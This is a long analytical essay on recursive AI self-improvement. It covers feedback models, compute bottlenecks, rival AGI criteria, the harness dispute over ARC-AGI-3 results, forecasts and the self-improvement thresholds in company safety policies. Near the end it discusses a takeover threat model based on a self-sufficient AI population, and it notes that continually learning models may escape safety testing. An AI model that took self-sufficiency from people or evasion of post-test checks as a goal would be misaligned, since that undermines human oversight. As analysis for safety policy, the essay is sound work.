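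Improvements start to help sooner when rounds are shorter, just as savings grow faster when interest compounds more often. With *r* and *k* both equal to 1, capability after a year is 2 times its starting level with one round, 2.25 times with two, and 2.71 times with daily rounds. Even infinitely many rounds would give only 2.72 times. The advantage is larger when *r* is above 1, but it still comes from using improvements earlier and does not justify assuming a fixed gain per round.

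Comparing the criteria requires estimating how much each kind of loop gains in a year and how much of that gain lasts. A real-time learner that starts over with every task may complete millions of rounds without improving in the long term. Cursor updates Composer every few hours, but the improvements it has reported are modest. Training a successor is much slower, but each round can change the architecture, the data and the training method together.

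### How strong the feedback is now

The most direct attempt to estimate the present strength of the loop comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it occurs in their model if

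*a* × *b* × *c* > 1

- *a* is the return to research, which compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in the people and computing power devoted to research. Efficiency improves when a model needs less computing power to reach the same capability.
- *b* is the increase in research productivity from slightly better AI.
- *c* is the increase in AI capability from more efficient algorithms.

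Cunningham and colleagues set *a* to 1 because efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. The historical relationship between computing power and ECI scores gives a *c* of about 6.5, so tripling training efficiency adds about 7 points. The product exceeds 1 only if *b* is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra ECI point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

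They estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. This makes the product about 0.6, so the feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration on its own. AI can still speed up research considerably while the product is below 1.

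The estimate depends on some rough assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues consider the engineers' fourfold figure very likely too high, which would make the feedback weaker than 9%. But an average over 16 points may hide a recent increase, and they believe each point is now worth more than it used to be. The return to research is also uncertain. They take the tripling of efficiency from a 2024 study, but also list a later estimate of a tenfold improvement each year. If that estimate were right and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and feedback of 9% would be enough. In a note published by METR, two members of the team described the calibration as "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

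In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI questions whether a single measure of capability is enough. In a model with only one measure, enough first-year students could replace the best researcher in the world. Tadepalli therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only the share grows, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and if only efficiency grows, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research.

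Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both have to exceed 1 for an explosion. Both estimates are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew values at random from plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges come from noisy historical data. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest progress in efficiency produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

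These findings are compatible with the 9% estimate. Cunningham and colleagues measure how much AI has helped so far, whereas Tadepalli asks what the loop would do if AI kept taking over tasks at the recent rate. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed to run experiments and train new models, so it cannot show whether a shortage of computing power would stop the loop.

### Lossy self-improvement

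Nathan Lambert, who used to lead post-training for the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI, expects friction to prevent a runaway loop. In his March 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that models are becoming central to AI development, but argues that RSI also requires each model to bring bigger gains than the last and the loop to run without losing efficiency. He expects neither, and thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

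One of Lambert's reasons is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error on test data, but a lower error does not always make a model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says that in post-training, over 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things. He also recalls that AutoML caused excitement when he was a doctoral student but never changed his own work.

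Cunningham and colleagues partly answer this argument by arguing that the loop requires only the abilities that help to improve algorithms, so it could accelerate while AI remained poor at much else. However, their model also supports Lambert's view, because it allows for bursts of growth that die out. Suppose AI can improve only one of two training steps that each use half the computing power. By Amdahl's law, the total computing power needed can then fall by at most half, and the loop stalls until AI learns to improve the other step.

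Lambert next argues that a researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The agents are also similar, so they tend to try the same things. A reader commenting on Interconnects asks whether these limits are permanent or temporary. Lambert expects AI managers to face the same problem soon, but gives no evidence that their limit would be close to the human one.

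Growth could accelerate despite duplicated work, which the growth equation already includes. If *λ* is 0.5, 10,000 agents achieve only as much as 100 would without duplication, but growth could still accelerate as long as *β* was below 0.5. Lambert shows convincingly that there are losses, but whether they stop an acceleration depends on their size, which he does not estimate.

Lambert also points out that people decide who gets a company's money and chips, and he doubts they would hand billions of dollars of computing power to AI for research without supervision. This limits the loop only as long as companies keep making that choice, and he does not consider it a large source of friction.

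His forecast of linear progress is hard to test without an agreed scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But each fixed gain in Elo multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by the same amount, so the same progress is exponential when measured by those odds. Ord uses this example to show that the shape of a growth curve often depends on the measure. The choice of measure has much less effect on whether the curve has a vertical asymptote, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

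### Computing power and experiments

Even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers would need computers to test their ideas. Their effect on growth depends on whether good thinking can replace experiments. More researchers might design better experiments or learn the same things from smaller ones. But some ideas may work only in large models, and researchers would have to wait for the results of those experiments.

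Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how well researchers and computing power substitute for each other. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period. If companies use more than 1% more computing power per employee when its relative price falls by 1%, the two are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated an increase of about 2.6%, which suggests that extra AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

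Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments close to the size of the leading models instead of raw computing power. These experiments had become more expensive relative to salaries as the models grew, yet companies spent a larger share of their money on computing. The estimated ability to substitute researchers for experiments was about zero, which means that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments. An intelligence explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as algorithms improved that human researchers alone could have caused one. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

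The data are not enough to determine which of the two versions is right. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They took that ratio from a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. An error in this assumption matters most for the second version, because it treats the number of large experiments as constant.

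Training new models could be another bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would add nothing until a company had enough chips to use them. They also suggest a more optimistic explanation, that researchers looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected computing power to keep growing. If it stopped growing, researchers might find other methods that work well with a fixed amount.

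The supply of chips also responds to AI progress. Better models earn more money, which pays for more computing power, creating another feedback loop besides the one through research. Cunningham and colleagues expect the wider economic loops to be slower, and companies may also struggle to find power, capital and places to build. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

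## Which criterion should mark general intelligence

When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

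Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has several definitions. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI models on unfamiliar puzzles, defines it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

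None of these definitions refers to AI that improves AI, but people often treat one of the three criteria for RSI as the sign that AGI has arrived. They could mean that the criterion is necessary (no system can be AGI without meeting it), sufficient (every system that meets it is AGI) or merely indicative (meeting it makes AGI more likely). Oxygen, for example, is necessary but not sufficient for a fire, and smoke is only indicative of one.

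### Training a successor

The argument for treating a model that trains its successor as AGI runs as follows:

1. Developing a better AI model takes general ability, because the work includes reasoning, writing, planning and judging evidence.
2. A system that can do all of this work will soon build successors with whatever human abilities it lacks.
3. AGI has therefore arrived, or is about to, when a model can train a better successor without people.

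The weakest premise is that AI research requires general ability. Good did not need this premise, because his machine surpassed people at every intellectual activity before it designed anything. Hendrycks and colleagues reject it. They define "Recursive AI" as AI that can independently carry out all of AI research and development and create markedly more advanced systems, and they list it separately from AGI, among the types of AI that could arrive before or after AGI.

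Their scoring system can show how far apart the two might be. It awards up to 10 points for each of ten abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, and a total of 100 means AGI. The last column below shows scores for an imaginary AI researcher that works only with text and forgets everything between sessions.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Text-only researcher |
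|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 55 |

The imaginary researcher scores slightly lower than GPT-5, but with good notes it might develop better models than any human team. If it could, the ability to train a successor would not be sufficient for AGI under this definition. That ability isn't necessary either, because most well-educated adults could not develop a leading AI model.

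Evidence about today's agents gives the premise some support. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering but had poor judgement about which ideas to keep testing. Lee and Thompson report in *The five most important debates in AI right now* that the same team got similar results with newer models in September 2026. So the part of research that AI cannot yet do is the part that looks most like general judgement. But a company might train an AI to have good judgement about machine-learning experiments without giving it good judgement about anything else.

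Defenders can drop the claim that such a system is AGI and argue only that AGI will soon follow. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) gave AI an even chance of learning on the job as well as a person by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that he would put the date at the end of 2028. He expected automated research to speed up progress so much that a discovery that seemed likely to come in 2032 would come years earlier.

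Lee and Thompson, who present both sides of the debate, give a reason for doubt. Companies mostly improve their models with reinforcement learning, and a model can practise coding millions of times within days because the work happens entirely on a computer. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, calls such tasks "grindable". Thousands of copies of a model can attempt them from the same starting point, but nobody can rerun an election or the first ten years of a business. As evidence, Patel points to AI's slow progress in learning to use ordinary websites. It is easy to check whether an agent has placed the right order, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page.

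This objection would be decisive if training methods didn't change, but an automated researcher might invent one that needs far less practice. Kokotajlo's forecast depends on that happening. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also replied to Patel's 2025 essay, expected full automation of AI research before AI could learn on the job as efficiently as the best people. If he is right, a model that trains its successor would be an early sign of AGI, and how soon AGI followed would depend on how quickly the successors acquired the missing abilities.

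### Continual learning

Patel's 2025 essay contains most of the argument for continual learning:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they learn on the job.
2. An AI that matches people at work must also learn on the job.
3. It can do so only if what it learns in use changes its weights.
4. Models with frozen weights are therefore not AGI, and continual learning is the step they are missing.

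Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast. He rated the models five out of ten at tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He still hired people for this work because they noticed small things and improved, whereas a model lost its understanding of his preferences when the session ended. He compared writing better prompts to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. He estimated that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped completely.

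He also thought that continual learning might be enough to take AI well beyond human level. Copies of one model could do many different jobs and pool what they learned, so the model might quickly become a superintelligence in practice even if its algorithms never improved again. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he claimed only that continual learning is necessary. He wrote that AGI was not imminent if models did not soon learn on the job by themselves.

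Continual learning alone is not enough for general intelligence. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learns from its users every few hours, and nobody would call it AGI for that reason. It is more plausible that a model with all of today's other abilities would become AGI if it could also learn like an employee.

Hendrycks and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that the gap is serious. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, which they test with requests such as recalling the plot of a film from last weekend. They call this lack of storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck, and write that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on storage would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limited what it could do. They regard very long context windows as a workaround that makes a system look more general than it is.

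Their scoring nevertheless deducts 10 points out of 100 from a system with no lasting memory. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that this penalty is no larger than the one for a complete lack of speed. He argues that a slow system can still learn, but one that retains nothing cannot build on experience. He proposes weighting the abilities by how central they are to human intelligence.

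However, Reynolds's illustrative weights give memory storage only 7%. Applied to the scores in the table, they raise GPT-5 from 57% to about 64%, although his objection implies that its score should fall. His other proposal fits the objection better. He wants testers to teach a system something and check after a delay whether it still knows it without outside aids.

Another remedy is to change how the scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses geometric means, which multiply scores so that strengths cannot make up for a very low score. GPT-5 scored 100, 0, 25 and 50 on the four parts of working memory. The ordinary average of these scores is 43.8, but the paper's geometric mean is 1.9. A zero for memory storage would pull down an overall score in the same way. Researchers can agree on what GPT-5 can and cannot do and still choose different averages, because the choice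 depends on what they think "general" should mean.

### Whether the learning has to reach the weights

The weakest premise in the argument for continual learning is that learning on the job has to change a model's weights. In his later essay, Patel presents the case against this premise, then explains why he disagrees with that case. Employees often need six months before they do more good than harm. If a model could keep six months of work in its context window and learn from it, updating the weights might be unnecessary. Optimists expect this to become possible because models have become better at learning within a session and researchers keep finding ways to lengthen the context.

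Patel's objection is partly about memory. His example, the open model Llama 3 70B, stores about 320 kilobytes for every token in its context. In pretraining, it stored only about 0.075 bits per token, or 35 million times less. He also notes that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens of context. At 320 kilobytes per token, that is about 320 gigabytes an hour, or 320 terabytes for a model that watched a screen for 1,000 working hours. Newer designs compress the context, but Patel thinks that people learn by turning experience into general lessons, not by keeping a full record of it.

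In an interview with Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that models might get worse at long contexts when a company trains them on short contexts and then offers them to users with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks do not carry over well to long ones, though he adds that he may be reading too much into it. The remark fits the optimists' view at least as well, because a company could fix such a problem by training on longer contexts.

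Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed to a different weakness in an interview that Patel published in November 2025, saying that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". Better storage would not fix this, because a model that kept every lesson permanently but generalised poorly would still need many examples of each one, and a single employer can rarely provide them. In the experiment by O'Neill and colleagues with invented facts, the model likewise retained very little unless it had seen many varied examples of each fact.

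Patel accepts this point and treats the two problems as closely connected. Learning in context needs far fewer examples than training the weights but takes up far more memory. He favours training the original model to make the predictions it would make with the whole session in its context, a form of distillation similar to the one in TT-RSI. If that worked, the model would learn in context first, and training would then transfer the results to its weights.

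Both sides accept that an AI should learn a job as well as an employee does, but they disagree about whether long contexts are enough. Researchers could test this by giving a model a complete record of six months in a job and comparing it with a person who had done the job for that long. Whether a mind without lasting memory could be generally intelligent is a separate question. People with severe anterograde amnesia may reason and converse normally although they cannot learn a new job. Under a definition based on work, they lack something essential, but few people would say they lack general intelligence.

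Continual learning would also be an awkward threshold because it will probably arrive gradually. Patel expected companies to release something under that name in 2026, but wrote that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years. People who agree that general intelligence requires continual learning could still disagree for years about whether a product has enough of it.

### Fast learning of new tasks

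Real-time learning has a claim to be the threshold if intelligence consists in learning quickly:

1. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, not the number of skills it already has.
2. A system is generally intelligent if it can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person.
3. Performance on unfamiliar games shows how efficiently a system learns in general.
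4. A system that matches people on such games is therefore AGI.

François Chollet, who created the first ARC test, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a single skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any skill with enough training data or programming. A chess program, for example, may beat every human player and still be unable to learn draughts.

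ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, continues this approach with ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. Players must explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan how to win. The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve all of them. The foundation also counts actions, so a player who tries everything at random does worse than one who understands the game quickly. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

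The weakest premise is that such games measure learning in general, and ARC Prize does not accept the conclusion. Astra's results in September 2026 show why.

### Astra and the two harnesses

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, which are scaffolds that control what information a model receives and keeps. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long sessions. The table shows Astra's scores at several settings for how much it reasons.

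| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Whether a system learns "as efficiently as a human" depends on which resource one counts. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but it was much less efficient in money. ARC Prize had paid its human players roughly $13 per game, while each of Astra's runs through the test cost between about $17,000 and $50,000.

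OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, described the model's evaluation results as state of the art. ARC Prize called the ARC-AGI-3 scores a major milestone but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, added that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW. Many reports had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and TNW admitted that its own coverage had too. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

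OpenAI had defended its choice of harness before Astra appeared. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the effect of the same two features on Sol. With both enabled, Sol completed all six levels of one game, whereas no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

There is a good argument for each harness. Human players remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, so a model that keeps its reasoning plays under conditions closer to theirs. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies and leaves the model to decide what to remember. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way, so it treats success with the Standard harness as necessary for AGI. On that view, Astra's score of 62.7% is evidence against calling it AGI.

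Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score changed around the launch, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the public post. OpenAI said that it always checks results before publication and that such adjustments are normal. ARC Prize's table lists both 98.6% and 99.9%, at different levels of effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched settings. The change is too small to affect the argument about AGI.

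Even a score of 100% with either harness would leave much of human learning untested. ARC Prize warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. They also don't test whether a model would remember a game a week later or could learn a skill that takes people months.

If the games measured learning in general, a model that improved so much on them should also improve on most other tasks. The early evidence was mixed. According to TNW, Astra scored 61 on a broad index of tests by the company Artificial Analysis, the same as Sol, and got worse at some tasks, including reasoning over long contexts. Artificial Analysis then replaced the index with harder versions, and within days of the launch Astra shared first place. The old index may have been too easy to show the difference,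 but one test of fast learning is still only an indication of general ability.

### A level of ability or a process

The remaining position is that none of the criteria should mark AGI:

1. AGI is a level of ability that a system has at a particular time.
2. RSI is a process that changes ability over time.
3. A system can reach a level of ability through different processes, and the same process can run at different levels.
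4. No criterion for RSI can therefore mark AGI.

According to Axios, OpenAI said that Astra was the first of its models to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training. This brings OpenAI closer to a model that trains its successor. But if people had supervised the training equally well, Astra would have the same abilities, and the case for calling it AGI would be just as strong.

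The argument's weakest premise is that RSI is only a process, because each criterion also involves an ability. A company might forbid a model to do AI research even though it could train an excellent successor, in which case the ability would exist without the process. Hendrycks and colleagues count the storage of new memories as one of the ten parts of general intelligence, and ARC Prize defines AGI entirely by the ability to learn. The argument shows that AGI does not require improvement to be under way, but not that a system could be AGI without being able to learn.

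Cotra avoids the term AGI where she can because she thinks people have watered it down. She proposes a milestone she considers more concrete, a "completely self-sufficient AI population". Such a population would consist of AI systems and the robots, factories and power plants that support them, and it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to repair their equipment, mine raw materials, make chips and eventually invent new technology as their old resources ran out. In terms of her earlier milestones, AI alone would have to be at least adequate for all of AI production.

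The milestone depends on what people build as well as on what AI can do. If AI could run power plants but people still ran them all, the AI population might not survive without people. Cotra regards this as an advantage. She expects companies to automate each part of the industry as soon as they can, and anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future.

Cotra's milestone of self-sufficiency, the point at which AI no longer needs people, does not require RSI. She expects that a self-sufficient AI population would train much more capable successors, but she leaves this out of the definition to keep the threshold minimal. AI could also be generally intelligent without being self-sufficient, since no well-educated adult can run a chip industry alone. She uses self-sufficiency instead of general intelligence because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and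 AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves.

This criterion has practical weaknesses as a threshold. Nobody can test it directly, and Cotra expects a period in which people still do a few tasks and it is unclear how hard those people would be to replace. She also thinks the criterion would be met late, and that policymakers may need weaker versions, such as one based on the number of people required to keep a given AI population going.

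### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

Much of the disagreement about thresholds comes from using different definitions. The table shows which criteria are necessary or sufficient under each of the three definitions from the start of this discussion.

| AGI is AI that can | Training a successor | Continual learning | Fast learning of new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities | Neither | Necessary | Necessary |
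| Outperform people at most valuable work | Neither | Depends on the facts | Depends on the facts |
| Learn any human skill as efficiently as a person | Necessary, as some people can learn to do AI research | Necessary if a skill has to last | Necessary and sufficient |

People who answer differently because they start from different rows disagree about what words mean. The entries in the middle row depend on facts, such as whether an AI could do most jobs with skills it acquired before release.

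Claims that AGI has arrived are hard to assess without a definition. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after Astra's release that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither he nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. No test for AGI is generally accepted either, so Huang and Knoop could agree on every result in ARC Prize's table and still disagree about whether Astra is AGI.

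Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviews researchers, about a similar confusion. She had sat on a panel whose moderator defined AGI as AI that could do everything the best human experts can. The panel's members expected AGI soon, but eight of the ten other panellists then predicted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she asked how both could be true, they questioned what AGI really means and said that in a way it already existed.

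By contrast, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee use the same definition of self-sufficient AI but disagree by decades about when to expect it. In their conversation, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra considers it more likely than not within 10 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and thinks it may never happen.

Their reasons concern robots and factories. Lee doubts that robots will soon have hands as good as human ones or work for years without expensive repairs. He also points out that much of what chip factory workers know is not in any textbook. Cotra thinks that software holds robots back more than their bodies do, and that AI could learn what the workers know through training or trial and error. They also disagree about how many people a largely automated AI industry would still need. Cotra finds it plausible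 that a few thousand would be enough, while Lee suspects it would take millions.

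## How forecasts and safety policies test for self-improvement

Cotra and Lee could tell their disagreement was real because they had agreed on which event they were forecasting. Forecasts of RSI often name different events, so two dates that seem to conflict may both be right. AI companies have a similar problem with their safety policies. The policies promise new precautions once AI speeds up AI research by a certain amount, so someone has to decide whether that has happened.

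### Forecasts and the events they name

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more in *Automating AI Research*, an issue of his newsletter Import AI. By this he meant an AI system powerful enough that it could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. His forecast is one of the more exact, and the table compares it with three others.

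| Who | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark | AI could plausibly build its own successor without people | 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
| Elon Musk | xAI fully automates the building of each model by the last | 2027 at the latest |
| OpenAI | AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | March 2028 (a goal) |
| Buck Shlegeris, AI safety researcher | An AI company builds superintelligence | About one in three by late 2027 |

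OpenAI could reach its goal in March 2028 even if the event Clark forecasts came years later. The Indian Express quotes the company as wanting a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", and a model could do that while people still chose the research goals and approved the training runs.

Musk was predicting what his company would do, while Clark was predicting what AI could do. These can differ, because a company might keep its researchers after it could manage without them, or remove them too early and get worse models. So the two forecasts may not conflict, even though Musk is confident of a date a year before the one to which Clark gives a 60% chance.

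Rodriguez reports Shlegeris's estimate in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode. If AI has to automate its own research before anyone can build superintelligence, Shlegeris's estimate implies at least a one-in-three chance of Clark's event by late 2027. That would be consistent with Clark's estimate of 60% by a year later. The two may therefore largely agree on when automation will arrive, even though Shlegeris's forecast sounds far more dramatic.

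A forecasting question also needs a resolution rule, which specifies the evidence that will settle it. Clark's wording would be hard to use for this because judges could disagree about what an AI system "could plausibly" do. His wording also doesn't specify how good the successor must be. The question needs to specify the size of the model too, since a question about a model of any size could resolve long before one about leading models. Clark expected that a model might train its successor from end to end within a year or two, but thought this would be harder for the leading models because they are expensive and many skilled people work on them.

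A stricter question might ask whether a company has published evidence, by 31 December 2028, that one of its leading models trained a replacement that outperformed it on a fixed set of research tasks. The question could also require that no human edited the code, selected the data or chose between training runs. Outsiders could answer it, but a "no" would miss any company that had succeeded in secret.

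Forecasts of how much AI progress will speed up are easier to check. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. *AI 2027* forecast a speed-up of about two times in early 2027. When METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had already roughly doubled, Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong.

### Anthropic's threshold

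Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the precautions the company plans to take as its models become more capable. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the policy's threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. One is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. This is close to the strict definition of RSI, except that the company does not have to replace anyone.

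The other route concerns the pace of progress. Anthropic must observe or expect two years' worth of normal progress in a single year, and the policy adds three conditions:

- The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
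- It must seem likely that the trend, if it continues, will lead to even greater acceleration.

This test doesn't depend on how much human work remains. A laboratory where people chose every goal could meet it if AI made their work fast enough, while a fully automated laboratory that progressed at the old speed would not, although it might cross the threshold by the other route. Because the test measures the loop's effect and not its structure, Anthropic doesn't need to show that a later improver is better than an earlier one. The condition about continued acceleration comes closest to the "recursive" part of RSI, but it requires a forecast.

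### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. In the second case, OpenAI would have to keep up the faster pace for several months.

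The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reached the acceleration level if its use had made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reached the automation level if it could do all the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost.

These companies therefore use similar kinds of tests with very different thresholds. A laboratory that progressed three times as fast as before, mostly because of AI, could pass Anthropic's threshold but remain well below OpenAI's.

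None of these thresholds tests for continual or real-time learning. Cursor's Composer receives new weights every few hours, but these updates would count only if they made AI research faster. The omission makes sense for policies about the speed of research, but a model that keeps learning may change after its safety tests, and a threshold for research speed would not detect the change.

### Shares of code and research

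The most widely quoted measures of automation come from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. The 80% figure doesn't measure how much of the research consists of writing code or how much each piece of code was worth.

Eight times as much code also doesn't mean eight times as much research. A reader of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa on what the increase implies described an extreme case. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as interpreting results. If coding became instant, they would have twice as much time for the other work, so they could use only twice as much code. An eightfold increase means either that the other work limits researchers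 less strictly than in this case or that much of the extra code contributes little.

The share of research that Claude "leads", which Anthropic put at 26% in August 2026, is closer to what people want to know because it covers whole tasks. However, Anthropic noted in its post on measuring the pace of AI development that its models had made the ratings. Like any share of tasks, the figure also doesn't show how long AI would need for the remaining 74%.

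OpenAI aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the goal by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had still intervened in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's definition also doesn't include choosing research goals, which matters most for full automation.

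Employees' own estimates are much higher. Anthropic staff who used the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

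A twelvefold gain in productivity could still be compatible with a mere doubling of progress, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If each normally contributes half, and only the algorithms start to improve faster, they have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double:

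½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2

If algorithms normally contribute more than half, a smaller increase is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI.

Researchers also need computing power to test their algorithms. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour, so two to three times as much progress requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Her rough estimate for late 2026 is a tenfold gain, which agrees well with the polls, but she calls it very uncertain.

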